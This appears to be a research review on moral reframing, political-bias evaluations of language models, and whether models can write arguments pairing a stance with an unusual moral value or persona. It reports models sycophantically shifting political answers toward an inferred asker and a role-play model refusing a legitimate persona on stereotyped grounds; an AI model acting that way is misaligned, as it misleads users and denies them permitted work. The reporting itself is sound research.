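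This evidence concerns what people feel when they read about wrongdoing, but a writer can feel angry and still write a measured answer. Evidence from texts is thinner. *Morality-based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* (2021) compared tweets in English and Japanese and found that the English tweets were more often positive for every moral foundation, while negative tweets about purity and loyalty made up a larger share in Japanese. Some of that gap may come from the tools that rated sentiment in each language. If the gap is real, the emotion that accompanies a value depends partly on convention, which a writer can depart from.

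Research on "moral contagion" measures how moral-emotional language relates to the sharing of posts, so it doesn't show that values and tone can't be separated. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) linked wider sharing to words that appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional ones. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages and then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million messages in all. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 20% more sharing in the original study, 15% in the replication and 12% in the pooled data.

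Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubt that correlations of this kind mean much. In a passage quoted by the science blog MindBlog (2022), they report that the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a message predicts wider sharing in four of six datasets. Experiments avoid that objection. In five experiments with 2,498 people, Brady and Van Bavel found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share the messages.

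Even if the effect is entirely real, it concerns which posts people share and doesn't show whether a writer could make the same moral point calmly. The method assumes that moral and emotional language can be separated, at least at the level of single words, because it distinguishes moral-emotional words from purely moral and purely emotional ones. The effect could still reach an archive indirectly. If each moral-emotional word raises shares by 12%, a post with three more of them gets about 40% more shares, so heated moral argument might be more common in the online material a model is trained on than in what people actually write.

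### Does a model's tone depend on the side it argues?

A language model could also tie tone to stance by hedging more, or using more heated language, on one side of a question. Two developers have published tests that come close to measuring this. Each company designed its own test and used its own model as the main grader.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating it with charged language, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, the worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference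 answers OpenAI wrote as good examples scored above zero.

Escalation, the fault closest to tone, was among the three most common. Charged liberal prompts also reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Someone who asks for an indignant answer in indignant words might therefore get a more heated answer for one side of the carbon tax debate than for the other. This is only a guess, because the difference was in objectivity as a whole, and a one-sided answer can be calm.

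Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is closer to what an archive needs because many of its prompts ask the model to argue a case. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair makes the same request from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

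| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The dashes mark figures missing from Anthropic's text. The comparison between companies is rough because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. When GPT-5 graded a subsample, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic also notes that the test covers mainly American politics and single short exchanges.

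The column on opposing views comes closest to measuring hedging, but it pools both sides. Sonnet 4.5's overall figure would still be 35% if 70% of the answers on one side contained a caveat and none on the other did. The even-handedness score would probably detect a gap that large, but it might miss a smaller one, such as "may" on one side and "will" on the other.

Outside tests give a more mixed picture. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. *Polistemics* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Qwen models as sources of information about German and Dutch parties. With good information, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The gaps between parties widened when the information was poor, and the average spread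 between the best- and worst-served party was 4.7 percentage points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. These gaps came mostly from differences in faithfulness to the information and in calibration, which is roughly whether an answer is open about what its information supports. Impartiality contributed little. A model may therefore sound equally fair to two parties and still express too much or too little certainty about one of them.

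Who appears to be asking can also change a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default and shifted right when the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican. The shift in the other direction was smaller for all six. The models also tended to treat an unidentified asker as wanting an answer a Democrat would give. A search program that writes "as a conservative, I'd like..." into half its requests could therefore produce differences between the sides that neutral requests would not.

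*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) directly rated hedging in persuasive messages by four models. With a plain prompt, average ratings ranged from 1.91 for Gemini to 3.10 for GPT, with Claude at 2.25 and Grok at 2.33. With a second prompt, labelled "info", every model hedged more, by 0.37 to 0.56 points. The averages combine both sides of each question, so we can't tell from them whether any model hedged more for one side. But the choice of model can affect hedging more than the choice between these two prompts. If a program used GPT for the answers in favour of the tax and Gemini for those against, tone and stance would probably be correlated even if each model treated both sides alike.

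## Can people argue well for unusual combinations?

People can argue competently for a stance using a value more common among its opponents, but few do so unprompted. Psychologists call this technique moral reframing. For example, a supporter of same-sex marriage writing to conservatives might say little about equal rights and describe gay couples as proud, patriotic Americans. That text belongs in an unusual cell because, in surveys, loyalty is associated with the right, while support for same-sex marriage is associated with the left.

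Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published the best-known experiments on reframing in 2015. Two of their six studies were about what people write, and four were about how readers respond. None varied the tone, so the results apply only to combinations of stance and value.

### What people write without a hint

In the first study, 93 liberals who favoured same-sex marriage wrote four or five sentences to convince conservatives who opposed it. Feinberg and Willer told them that real conservatives would read the arguments, and that persuasive writers would enter a draw for $50. In the second, 84 conservatives who wanted English to be the official language of the United States wrote arguments for liberals who did not. Research assistants then marked which values each argument appealed to, counting care and fairness as liberal and the binding foundations as conservative.

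| | Liberals on same-sex marriage | Conservatives on official English |
|---|---|---|
| Made a moral argument | 86% | 79% |
| Appealed to their own side's values | 74% | 70% |
| Appealed to the audience's values | 9% | 8% |
| Attacked the audience's values | 34% | 14% |

Only 15 of the 177 writers appealed to the other side's values. The liberals attacked conservative values four times as often as they appealed to them, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law.

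Probably fewer than 9% of these texts would fall in an unusual cell. The assistants could mark one argument for both sets of values, so a writer whose main reason was equal rights could still count as appealing to loyalty, whereas an archive sorts by the main reason. These writers also had an opponent in mind and a small prize to win, unlike most people who give their opinion on a tax.

Published writing on climate change leans the same way. *Green and Good?* (2024), an experiment on climate messages, cites Feinberg and Willer's earlier finding that American opinion pieces and public service announcements often relied on care. *Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?* covered 1,039 Norwegian opinion articles from five years, which increasingly stressed care and equality over loyalty, authority and purity. A patriotic case for a carbon tax is therefore likely to be harder to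 find than one based on suffering or justice.

### Do reframed arguments move readers?

Feinberg and Willer wrote the arguments for the other four studies themselves, at roughly 260 to 350 words each. They drew on a dictionary of moral words and checked in pilot tests that each text represented the intended value. They argued for universal health care on grounds of purity, warning that uninsured people mean more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. To argue for military spending on grounds of fairness, they presented the armed forces as a way for disadvantaged people to reach equal standing. They appealed to loyalty to support same-sex marriage, and they argued for making English the official language by claiming that immigrants who learned it would find better jobs and face less discrimination.

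Readers then rated their support from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the targeted readers' support was after the reframed text than after the comparison text, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Position | Value used | Comparison text | Targeted readers | All readers in study | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | Purity | Fairness case | Conservatives | 258 | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
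| Universal health care | Purity | Fairness case | Conservatives | 258 | 0.26 (−0.02 to 0.54) |
| High military spending | Fairness | Loyalty and authority case | Liberals | 306 | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | Fairness case | Conservatives | 261 | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | History of skiing | Conservatives | 261 | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| Official English | Fairness | History of neckties | Liberals | 278 | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

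All six differences favour the reframed text, but four of the intervals reach zero or nearly do. The health care and military studies had no neutral text, so their differences may have arisen because the usual argument put readers off, rather than because the reframed one persuaded them. The usual argument did not put conservatives off in the marriage study, where those who read the fairness case were about as supportive as those who read a neutral text about skiing.

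The estimates for "conservatives" are for a reader one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average. The samples leaned left, so this reader is less conservative than one might expect. In the marriage study, such a reader sits at about 4.9 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative.

Researchers who know the theory have an advantage over ordinary writers, so Feinberg and Willer also tested some of the arguments that their participants had written. They showed 364 liberals a conservative's argument for official English, either a reframed one or an ordinary moral one. The reframed arguments were more persuasive. When 339 conservatives read liberals' arguments for same-sex marriage, the reframed ones were no more persuasive than the others. Only seven conservatives and eight liberals had written a reframed argument, so both results depend on a handful of texts.

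### Recognising, choosing and learning

People are much better at spotting a reframed argument than at producing one. Feinberg and Willer showed 171 liberals the two cases for same-sex marriage, and 105 conservatives the two cases for military spending, and asked which would better persuade the other side. Among the liberals, 64% chose the reframed text, and 80% of those would have used it, or about half of all the liberals. Among the conservatives, 85% chose it, and 94% of those would have used it, or about four-fifths of all the conservatives.

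Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, gave people a more direct choice. They asked 249 American liberals who were concerned about the environment to imagine opening a workshop for conservative neighbours. The participants chose between two messages of nearly the same content and length, one in liberal terms and one appealing to loyalty, authority and purity. Most (73%) chose the second. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla conclude that the main reason people seldom reframe is that they don't think of it. That seems likely, though choosing a finished message is also much easier than writing one.

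If people simply don't think of it, teaching should help. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, used a six-question quiz to test an online course called Perspectives, whose five to eight half-hour lessons include an introduction to the moral foundations. Each quiz question described a liberal or conservative with a given position on a policy and asked which of four arguments would be the most effective moral argument for changing that person's mind. For a conservative who opposes universal health care, the correct answer was about the nation's standing and patriotic families.

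In the first of two studies, the researchers randomly assigned university classes to take the course early or late. Students who had taken it got 61% of the answers right, against 49% for those who had not yet taken it, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. Guessing would give 25%. In the second study, 300 students took the same quiz before and after the course, and their average rose from 3.36 to 4.07 out of six. Both differences amount to about 0.7 of a question.

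The second study had no comparison group, so some of its gain may come from seeing the quiz twice. The first is stronger on that point, but its main result covers only 320 of the 775 students who enrolled, mostly because many never provided quiz scores. Two of the three researchers work for the institute that makes Perspectives. The main difficulty for an archive is that the students didn't write any arguments. A course that teaches the moral foundations and then asks students to match arguments to them will raise scores even if the students can't write a decent paragraph. Selterman and colleagues acknowledge that a writing task might give different results.

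They also describe a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and colleagues that comes closer to composing an argument. Canvassers went door to door, listened for the moral value a resident expressed, and made the case for abortion rights in terms of that value. Residents became more supportive, so people can evidently be coached to fit a reason to a listener in conversation. But if the resident talked about fairness, the canvasser made a fairness argument for abortion rights, which is a common combination of stance and value.

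### Climate messages and the wrong guess about values

The evidence closest to the carbon tax is less favourable to reframing. *Green and Good?* registered its predictions in advance and tested 715 adults in the United States. All six groups read a short general statement about climate change, and five then read a moral argument for protecting the climate, based on one moral foundation per group. The researchers also measured each reader's moral values, which many earlier studies had inferred from people's politics.

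Matching a message's value to the reader's values did not increase support for climate policies or make the message seem more effective than the general statement alone. But readers who gave little weight to care rated the care message as less effective than the general statement, and those who gave little weight to loyalty did the same with the loyalty message. Liberals also rated the loyalty message below the general statement, while conservatives rated the two about the same.

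The null result has several possible explanations. The messages were under 100 words long, about a third of the length of those in the 2015 studies. Opinion on climate policy may have hardened since the early experiments. The sample was 63% liberal, and average support was already 5.14 out of 7, which left less room for it to rise. But Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite five other papers in which reframing did not work or worked only in part, including a preregistered replication with environmental messages.

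Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, suggest another explanation, that persuaders often misjudge their audience's values. In three experiments with 3,455 people, care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages tailored to a person's actual top value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for climate policy across the political spectrum. Messages tailored to the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

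This fits the earlier finding that people of all politics rate care above loyalty. It also shows that an "unusual" reason can be one that few people on a side give, or one that is more common on the other side. Loyalty may be an unusual reason for supporting a carbon tax without being the usual reason for opposing one. If most conservatives put care first, an opponent who worries about cold houses and fuel bills is giving an ordinary conservative reason, even though care correlates slightly with the left.

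### What persuasion can prove

An archive needs texts that take the required stance, rest mainly on the required value and make sense. A text's persuasiveness is weak evidence that it meets any of these requirements. The purity argument for health care moved mildly conservative readers towards Obamacare. But many supporters of universal care want it out of compassion for the sick, and they might well reject an argument that treats the sick as a source of contamination. Such a text can persuade opponents and still be a poor example of why anyone holds the position.

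Readers may also respond more to who seems to be speaking than to the reasons given. *Moral Reframing and Process Dissociation*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, proposes that reframed messages work partly by signalling their source. A conservative who reads about duty and country may infer that the writer is also conservative and become more receptive before considering the argument. An incoherent text with the right vocabulary could make readers more receptive in the same way.

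Feinberg and Willer have some evidence that the content of the argument matters. Liberals who read the fairness case for military spending became more likely to agree that the military reduces inequality, and this change statistically accounted for part of their greater support, which suggests they had taken in the link between the value and the policy. But the study measured both after the reading, so they may have supported the policy first and then agreed with a convenient reason for it.

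Failure to persuade proves even less about how well someone argued. In the marriage study, liberals' support averaged 4.54 out of 5, so an excellent argument could hardly have raised it. The messages in *Green and Good?* did not reliably change anyone's policy views, yet readers could tell which value each one appealed to. They rated how well the message they had read fitted a description of each value, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the value it appealed to, the fairness message scored 4.21, the care message 3.96, the loyalty message 3.90, the purity message 3.78 and the authority message 3.09. The fairness, authority and purity messages each scored higher on their own value than all the other messages did, and the care and loyalty messages scored higher than most.

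This check is more useful for an archive than the persuasion results, because it tests whether a text is in the right cell. It doesn't test whether the intended value was the main reason, since each message could score well on several foundations. The readers also didn't judge whether the argument was sound.

### The objection from sincerity

A liberal could write a patriotic case for the tax only because conservatives might like it. One could object that such a text only imitates an answer, and that an archive full of them would misrepresent what people believe.

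Some of the people in Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's study felt this way. One participant suspected that the conservative message might work better in some places but rejected it as "too disingenuous". Participants who said they had chosen a message to stay true to their beliefs were more likely to have picked the liberal one. Each extra point they gave this reason on a seven-point scale raised the odds of that choice by 53%, and each extra point for effectiveness lowered them by 39%. People gave these ratings after choosing, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

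The discomfort was common but slight. Those who chose the conservative message rated their negative feelings about it, such as feeling dishonest or impure, at 1.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, and expected a rating of 1.16 if they used the liberal message. Some felt no conflict. One explained that not being a conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either".

That participant's answer seems right to me for stored texts, because a writer can use words as a tactic that someone else would write out of conviction.

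Sincerity matters for the archive if no informed supporter of the stance could honestly give the reason, but an author's reluctance to give it does not show that no supporter could.

The marriage study is a rough test of whether supporters of same-sex marriage could argue well for it on grounds of loyalty. Readers rated how far each text resonated with their own values, from 1 to 5. Feinberg and Willer's regression results imply that liberals rated the loyalty case about 0.5 points below the fairness case, but about 2.2 points above the article on skiing. So the patriotic argument was not alien to people who already favoured same-sex marriage. The comparison with skiing probably overstates how well the argument fit their values, because liberals could also have been responding to a conclusion they liked.

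A writer's attitude toward the audience can still harm the text. Two participants who chose the conservative message explained their choice by saying that conservatives lack compassion or don't care about the poor. Someone who believes this may write for a caricature, which would weaken the answer even if the combination of stance and value were sound.

### Which unusual cells have people filled?

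Under the survey pattern, five pairs of stance and value are unusual on the carbon tax: support based on loyalty, authority or purity, and opposition based on care or fairness. Each pair comes in two strengths of stance and three tones, so the unusual pairs account for 30 of the 75 cells.

The evidence that people can argue well for unusual combinations is strongest for support based on loyalty or purity. *Green and Good?* has recognisable climate messages for both, and the 2015 studies add persuasive examples on marriage and health care. The evidence for support based on authority is less certain, because readers found that value hardest to recognise. All three climate messages argue for protecting the climate in general, so a writer would still have to connect the value to a tax.

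The evidence for opposition based on fairness comes from other right-leaning positions, on military spending and official English. Opposition based on care has the least experimental support. The quiz by Selterman and colleagues includes a one-sentence care argument for police budgets, that the police protect vulnerable communities, but nobody tested whether it persuades. Still, Reinero and colleagues' finding about conservatives' top value suggests that this combination should be among the easiest to fill with answers.

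These experiments provide at most one example for each pair, or five of the 30 cells. The researchers did not ask anyone to argue tentatively from purity or indignantly from authority, or to vary the size of the change. Editing an existing argument might fill many of the remaining cells, but changing its value can also change the tone that readers hear. In Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's study, participants who rejected the conservative message and gave further reasons most often complained that it sounded pushy or strident. Several who chose it thought the liberal message was the antagonistic one, because it mentioned "greedy corporations".

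## Can language models write the unusual combinations?

Language models can usually write for an unusual combination, but less reliably than for a common one. In a test published in 2024, models missed the requested stance on political topics about three times as often when the combination was unusual. The models tested are now several generations old. Newer experiments mostly use small open models, and many ask the model to choose an answer rather than write one.

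### A liberal who wants a bigger army

Liu and colleagues, who counted the Americans with a belief typical of the other side, also tested how well language models write as such people. They built each persona from a demographic label and a stance on one issue. The labels came in three pairs: liberal and conservative, black and white, and male and female. For each pair, they chose the twenty relevant stances on which the two groups differed most in Pew's surveys. A conservative who favours a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is an unusual combination, because that stance is more common among liberals.

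For each persona, seven models each wrote 50 statements that such a person would agree with and other people would not. They also wrote statements for each stance without any label. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested stance or the opposite one. Crowd workers judged 1,200 of the statements and agreed closely with GPT-4. The table shows the share of statements that supported the requested stance, averaged over the seven models.

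| Topic | No label | Common combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On politics, adding the expected label to a stance hardly changed the score, while adding the unexpected one lowered it by about 16 points. So the models could write for these stances when the unexpected label was left out. When they failed, they sometimes wrote for the stance that people with that label usually take. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models overgeneralise from patterns such as most liberals opposing higher military spending, and so write against it even when the prompt asks for a liberal who supports it.

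This is fairly good news for an archive, because its cells require a stance, a value and a tone, but no particular kind of author. A program that requests "a conservative's case for the carbon tax" could leave out the label "conservative". But a value may work like a label. If a model associates loyalty with opposition to environmental taxes, the word "loyalty" could pull an answer towards opposition, much as "conservative" does. This is only an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not test values.

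Larger models did better in the Tulu 2 family, but not among Llama 2's own chat models. The Tulu 2 models are versions of Llama 2 with different further training. The two small ones scored 24 and 26 points lower on unusual political personas than on common ones, and the two large ones scored 9 and 11 points lower. Llama 2's chat models scored about 15 points lower at either size. GPT-3.5 scored 100% on common political personas but 83.5% on unusual ones.

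How much a score of 75.9% limits a search program depends on whether the failures are concentrated in particular combinations. If every attempt independently had a 75.9% chance of success, four attempts would all fail only 0.3% of the time ($0.241^4$). But models that always failed on a quarter of the combinations and always succeeded on the rest would have nearly the same average, and more attempts would not fill the cells for the combinations they failed on.

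The score also covers stance alone. A statement in favour of a bigger army counts as a success whether or not any liberal would make it. Nor does it reflect how varied the statements are. GPT-3.5 had the highest scores but wrote the least varied text of the seven models, and all the models together wrote slightly less varied text for unusual personas than for common ones. (They also exaggerated the label a little less.)

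Some unusual cells may be harder to fill than others because of how developers train their models. Training on human feedback improved the scores of the Llama-based models for every group of stances, but the gains were larger for stances typical of liberals and women than for those typical of conservatives and men. An archive might therefore fill more easily on one side of the question, even if both sides have the same number of unusual cells.

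### Moral arguments made to order

Two years earlier, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Debater*, had built a system that takes a topic, a stance and a set of moral foundations, and returns an argument. It extends Project Debater, IBM's debating system, and works in four steps:

1. It retrieves sentences about the topic from an index of 400 million news articles.
2. A classifier labels each sentence with the foundations it appeals to. The system drops any sentence that appeals to none of them, or to one that the user did not request.
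3. It keeps the sentences that contain a claim or evidence and take the requested stance.
4. It groups them by theme, turns each theme into a paragraph and smooths the wording.

The system therefore writes very little itself. If no journalist has quoted a loyalty argument for a policy, the system has none to retrieve. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

They produced 60 arguments, for and against each of ten topics, in three versions: one based on care and fairness, one on the binding foundations, and one with no control over values. The two value-based cases against globalisation give recognisably different reasons. In the binding version, the objection is that globalisation has undermined old institutions and traditions. In the care and fairness version, it is that globalisation harms indigenous peoples and cannot end gender inequality by itself.

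Across all 60 arguments, though, the control was weak. Two of the researchers marked every passage that reflected a moral foundation. The binding foundations accounted for 66% of the moral content in the binding version and 68% in the version without control. The filter worked better for care and fairness, which rose from 32% of the moral content without control to 53% with it. One reason for the weak control is the classifier's errors. On 220 arguments that people had labelled, only about a fifth of its loyalty labels were correct.

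Three liberals and three conservatives then ranked the three versions by how effectively each supported or challenged their own view. The table shows the average rank, where 1 is best.

| Version | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Binding foundations | 2.17 | 2.23 |
| No control | 2.03 | 2.13 |

Both groups preferred care and fairness, the conservatives even more than the liberals. This agrees with Reinero and colleagues' finding that most conservatives put care first, but six readers is a very small sample. The binding version's low rank is also hard to interpret, because its moral content was so close to that of the uncontrolled version.

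Alshomary and colleagues showed that a program can hold a stance fixed and shift the reasons somewhat, at least towards care and fairness. They did not report separate results for common and unusual pairs of stance and value, so their study doesn't show whether the program wrote the unusual pairs less well.

### When the training data lack a combination

The failures may occur because the model's training data contains many examples of each trait but few or none of the two together. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly with CompMCTG, a benchmark that uses reviews of products, films, hotels and restaurants with labels such as sentiment, topic and tense. A model trains on some combinations of labels and then has to write texts for combinations withheld from training. For example,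 it might train on positive reviews by men and negative reviews by women, and then have to write a negative review by a man.

The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, and every single label appears in the training data at all three:

- **Hold-Out** withholds one combination. The researchers repeat the test until each combination has had its turn.
- **ACD**, short for attribute compound divergence, withholds half of the combinations. An algorithm picks the half that makes the pairs of labels in training as different as possible from the pairs in the test.
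- **Few-Shot** trains on the smallest set of combinations that still includes every label.

Classifiers then check how often the generated texts have the requested labels. The table gives that accuracy for five of the ten methods, first on combinations from the training data and then on withheld ones.

| Method | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
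| Contrastive Prefix | 83.8% → 80.4% | 81.2% → 69.8% | 79.9% → 57.6% |
| Prior | 73.6% → 49.9% | 78.2% → 50.1% | 85.2% → 51.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | 62.6% → 40.8% | 63.0% → 42.1% | 62.8% → 43.0% |
| ChatGPT | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

Four methods in the benchmark, including CTRL and Contrastive Prefix, learn all the labels together. They lost 3 to 4 points when one combination was missing, 8 to 12 when half were missing, and 12 to 22 in the Few-Shot test. Prior learns each label separately and then searches for texts that satisfy them all. It lost about 24 points even when only one combination was missing.

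Zhong and colleagues think that a model treats a new combination as if it were a similar one from its training. If all its positive training texts about sport were in the past tense, a request for one in the present tense may produce "The book sparked my love for sports," which has the right topic and sentiment but the wrong tense. A model whose training texts used loyalty mainly in arguments against the carbon tax could fail in the same way. When asked for a loyalty argument in favour, it might write a loyalty argument against the tax or a care argument for it, which would leave the requested cell empty.

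The size of the drop also depends on which combinations are withheld. On one of the restaurant datasets, CTRL and a similar method lost almost no accuracy when the researchers withheld half of the combinations at random. When they withheld the half that ACD selects, CTRL lost about 6% of its accuracy and the other method 2%. The rare combinations in human opinion are the ones in which stance and value conflict, so a test that withholds combinations at random would probably make a model look better than it is.

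The size of these drops is weak evidence about moral arguments, because tense and sentiment are simpler than values and most of the methods steer language models that are small by today's standards. The benchmark also withholds some combinations completely, whereas the survey evidence suggests that people who combine a stance with an unusual value are rare but exist. A training procedure that rehearses recombined labels raised accuracy on the withheld combinations by at most 3.6 points.

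The last two rows of the table show LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT, which had no special training for this task, only five example texts in the prompt. ChatGPT was presumably trained on reviews of every kind, but it still lost about 7 points when it had to write a combination outside the set the examples came from, and LLaMA-2 lost about 20. The search loop in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* also puts stored texts into its prompts. If every loyalty answer in an archive opposes the tax, using them as examples could make a loyalty answer in favour harder to get.

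### Ignored traits and refused personas

The experiments from 2026 show several ways models can mishandle an unlikely person. The result closest to the persona failures of 2024 comes from *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models. Models given an "Authoritarian-Left" persona answered some questions on social issues in a libertarian direction. On those questions, they seem to have dropped the "authoritarian" part of the persona while keeping the "left" part. Refusals don't explain the result, because the models almost always answered. The paper suggests that such combinations may be rare in the training data, or that post-training and safety tuning change them. A carbon tax supporter who appeals to authority is a milder example of the same combination.

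Models can also ignore a trait altogether. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation, politics and personality. They sampled the attributes freely, then removed impossible people, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual ones. The models filled in a personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote self-introductions.

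In the dilemmas, the persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers, so the models were not falling back on political stereotypes. So small an effect may be reasonable, since each dilemma asks whether the narrator or the other people in the story are in the wrong, but the study has no human answers to compare with. The introductions also left out much of the profile. On average they stated the persona's gender 89% of the time, its politics 57% and its social class 23%. These figures come from a keyword search, which misses indirect hints, such as a mention of an expensive neighbourhood.

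On the personality questionnaire, nearly all the models gave more tightly clustered answers than people did, and raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely widened the range. Xiao and colleagues also cite Davide Paglieri and colleagues, who found that a model inventing personas by ordinary sampling produces too few unusual ones. A program that invents a large cast of characters to reach unusual cells may therefore keep getting the same few kinds of answer.

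A long description can also drown out the trait that the program cares about. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much a single trait changes a model's choice between two answers, A and B. For a prompt $P$, the model's preference is

$$z(P) = \log p(A \mid P) - \log p(B \mid P)$$

and the effect of a trait is the difference in $z$ between two prompts that differ only in that trait, such as high and low tolerance for risk. When the researchers put the trait into a full personal profile, it kept only 2 to 10% of the effect it had by itself. Suppose a trait alone multiplies the odds of answer A by four, which is an effect of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If 5% of that remains, the effect is 0.07, and the odds rise by only about 7%.

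These figures are for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no post-training. Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether the trait they tested has less effect because the other traits interfere with it or just because the prompt is longer. Either way, a request for an archive is probably safer if it names a stance, a value and a tone than if it embeds them in a life story.

A model can react strongly to a persona but in the wrong way. In a separate test on American survey questions, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. In six of eight comparisons, the version that reacted more to personas matched human answers less closely. On another set of questions, the models correctly identified the direction of a difference between two human groups only 57 to 70% of the time, whereas two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95%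 of the time.

A few models refuse to write an unusual combination at all. HER-32B, a role-play model that Xiao and colleagues tested, responded to one persona with "I'm sorry, but I can't adopt that persona." Its stated reasons were that an accountant could not have "no education" and that a neurotic, disagreeable person might not suit a stable accounting career. The first objection is fair in many countries, but the second is a stereotype. Many accountants are irritable, and the researchers had deliberately kept such people in the sample. They give no refusal rate, so such refusals may be rare.

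The search program can count refusals by itself, but it needs the judge to detect when a model replaces loyalty with care. A refusal is poor evidence that a cell is impossible. HER-32B labelled the accountant's profile contradictory, but the second reason it gave describes a kind of person who certainly exists.

### Can training preserve the odd opinion?

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to train models to keep opinions that don't fit the rest of a persona. One of their examples is a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. Their method, QuirkyMind, represents a persona's backstory both as text and as a compact numerical summary, then alternates between two kinds of training. One moves the model's internal representation of the persona towards the answer the real survey respondent gave and away from the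 other options. The other trains the model to put the answer into words.

Chu and colleagues tested QuirkyMind on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using backstories and answers from Pew's surveys. Average accuracy over seven topics rose from 27–29% to 38–41%. The largest gains were on politics, which they take as evidence that the method helps models override stereotypes. The table shows the accuracy on politics, with the spread where it was above zero.

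| Setting | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backstory in the prompt only | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| One question and answer as context | 30.5% ± 23.6 | 30.5% ± 23.6 | 13.8% |
| Full method, several turns | 48.4% | 30.8% ± 23.2 | 47.2% |

These results don't separate common opinions from unusual ones, so they can't show which kind improved. The baseline is also suspicious because three different models each scored exactly 13.8%, which is unlikely if they were weighing each persona's views. More likely, all three chose the same default option for nearly every question, and that option was right 13.8% of the time.

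The spreads of more than 20 points suggest something similar. Two runs scoring 13.8% and 47.2% would have an average of 30.5% and a standard deviation of 23.6, which are the figures in the middle row. Mistral's score with the full method is also 47.2%. Perhaps training sometimes moved a model from one default answer to another that happened to be right more often, which would raise its accuracy without making it any better at representing an unusual person. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but nothing in the table rules it out.

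Chu and colleagues compared common and unusual personas when the models wrote free text. Both groups scored almost the same, even before any training. But the scores measure how many words a text shares with a reference answer and how varied its vocabulary is. A text that argued fluently for the wrong side could score well on variety, and all the overlap scores were so low that they could hardly reveal a difference.

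### Frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from old or small models. The most recent large models in it are GPT-5.1 and Gemini. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave them briefing material and the personas of Democrats and Republicans, then compared their responses with people's. GPT-5.1's answers shifted in the wrong direction on questions about the opposing party and too far on questions about the persona's own party. Gemini's answers came close to the human result on the opposing party but shifted in the wrong direction on the persona's own. The paper attributes both patterns to stored partisan stereotypes that override the briefing.

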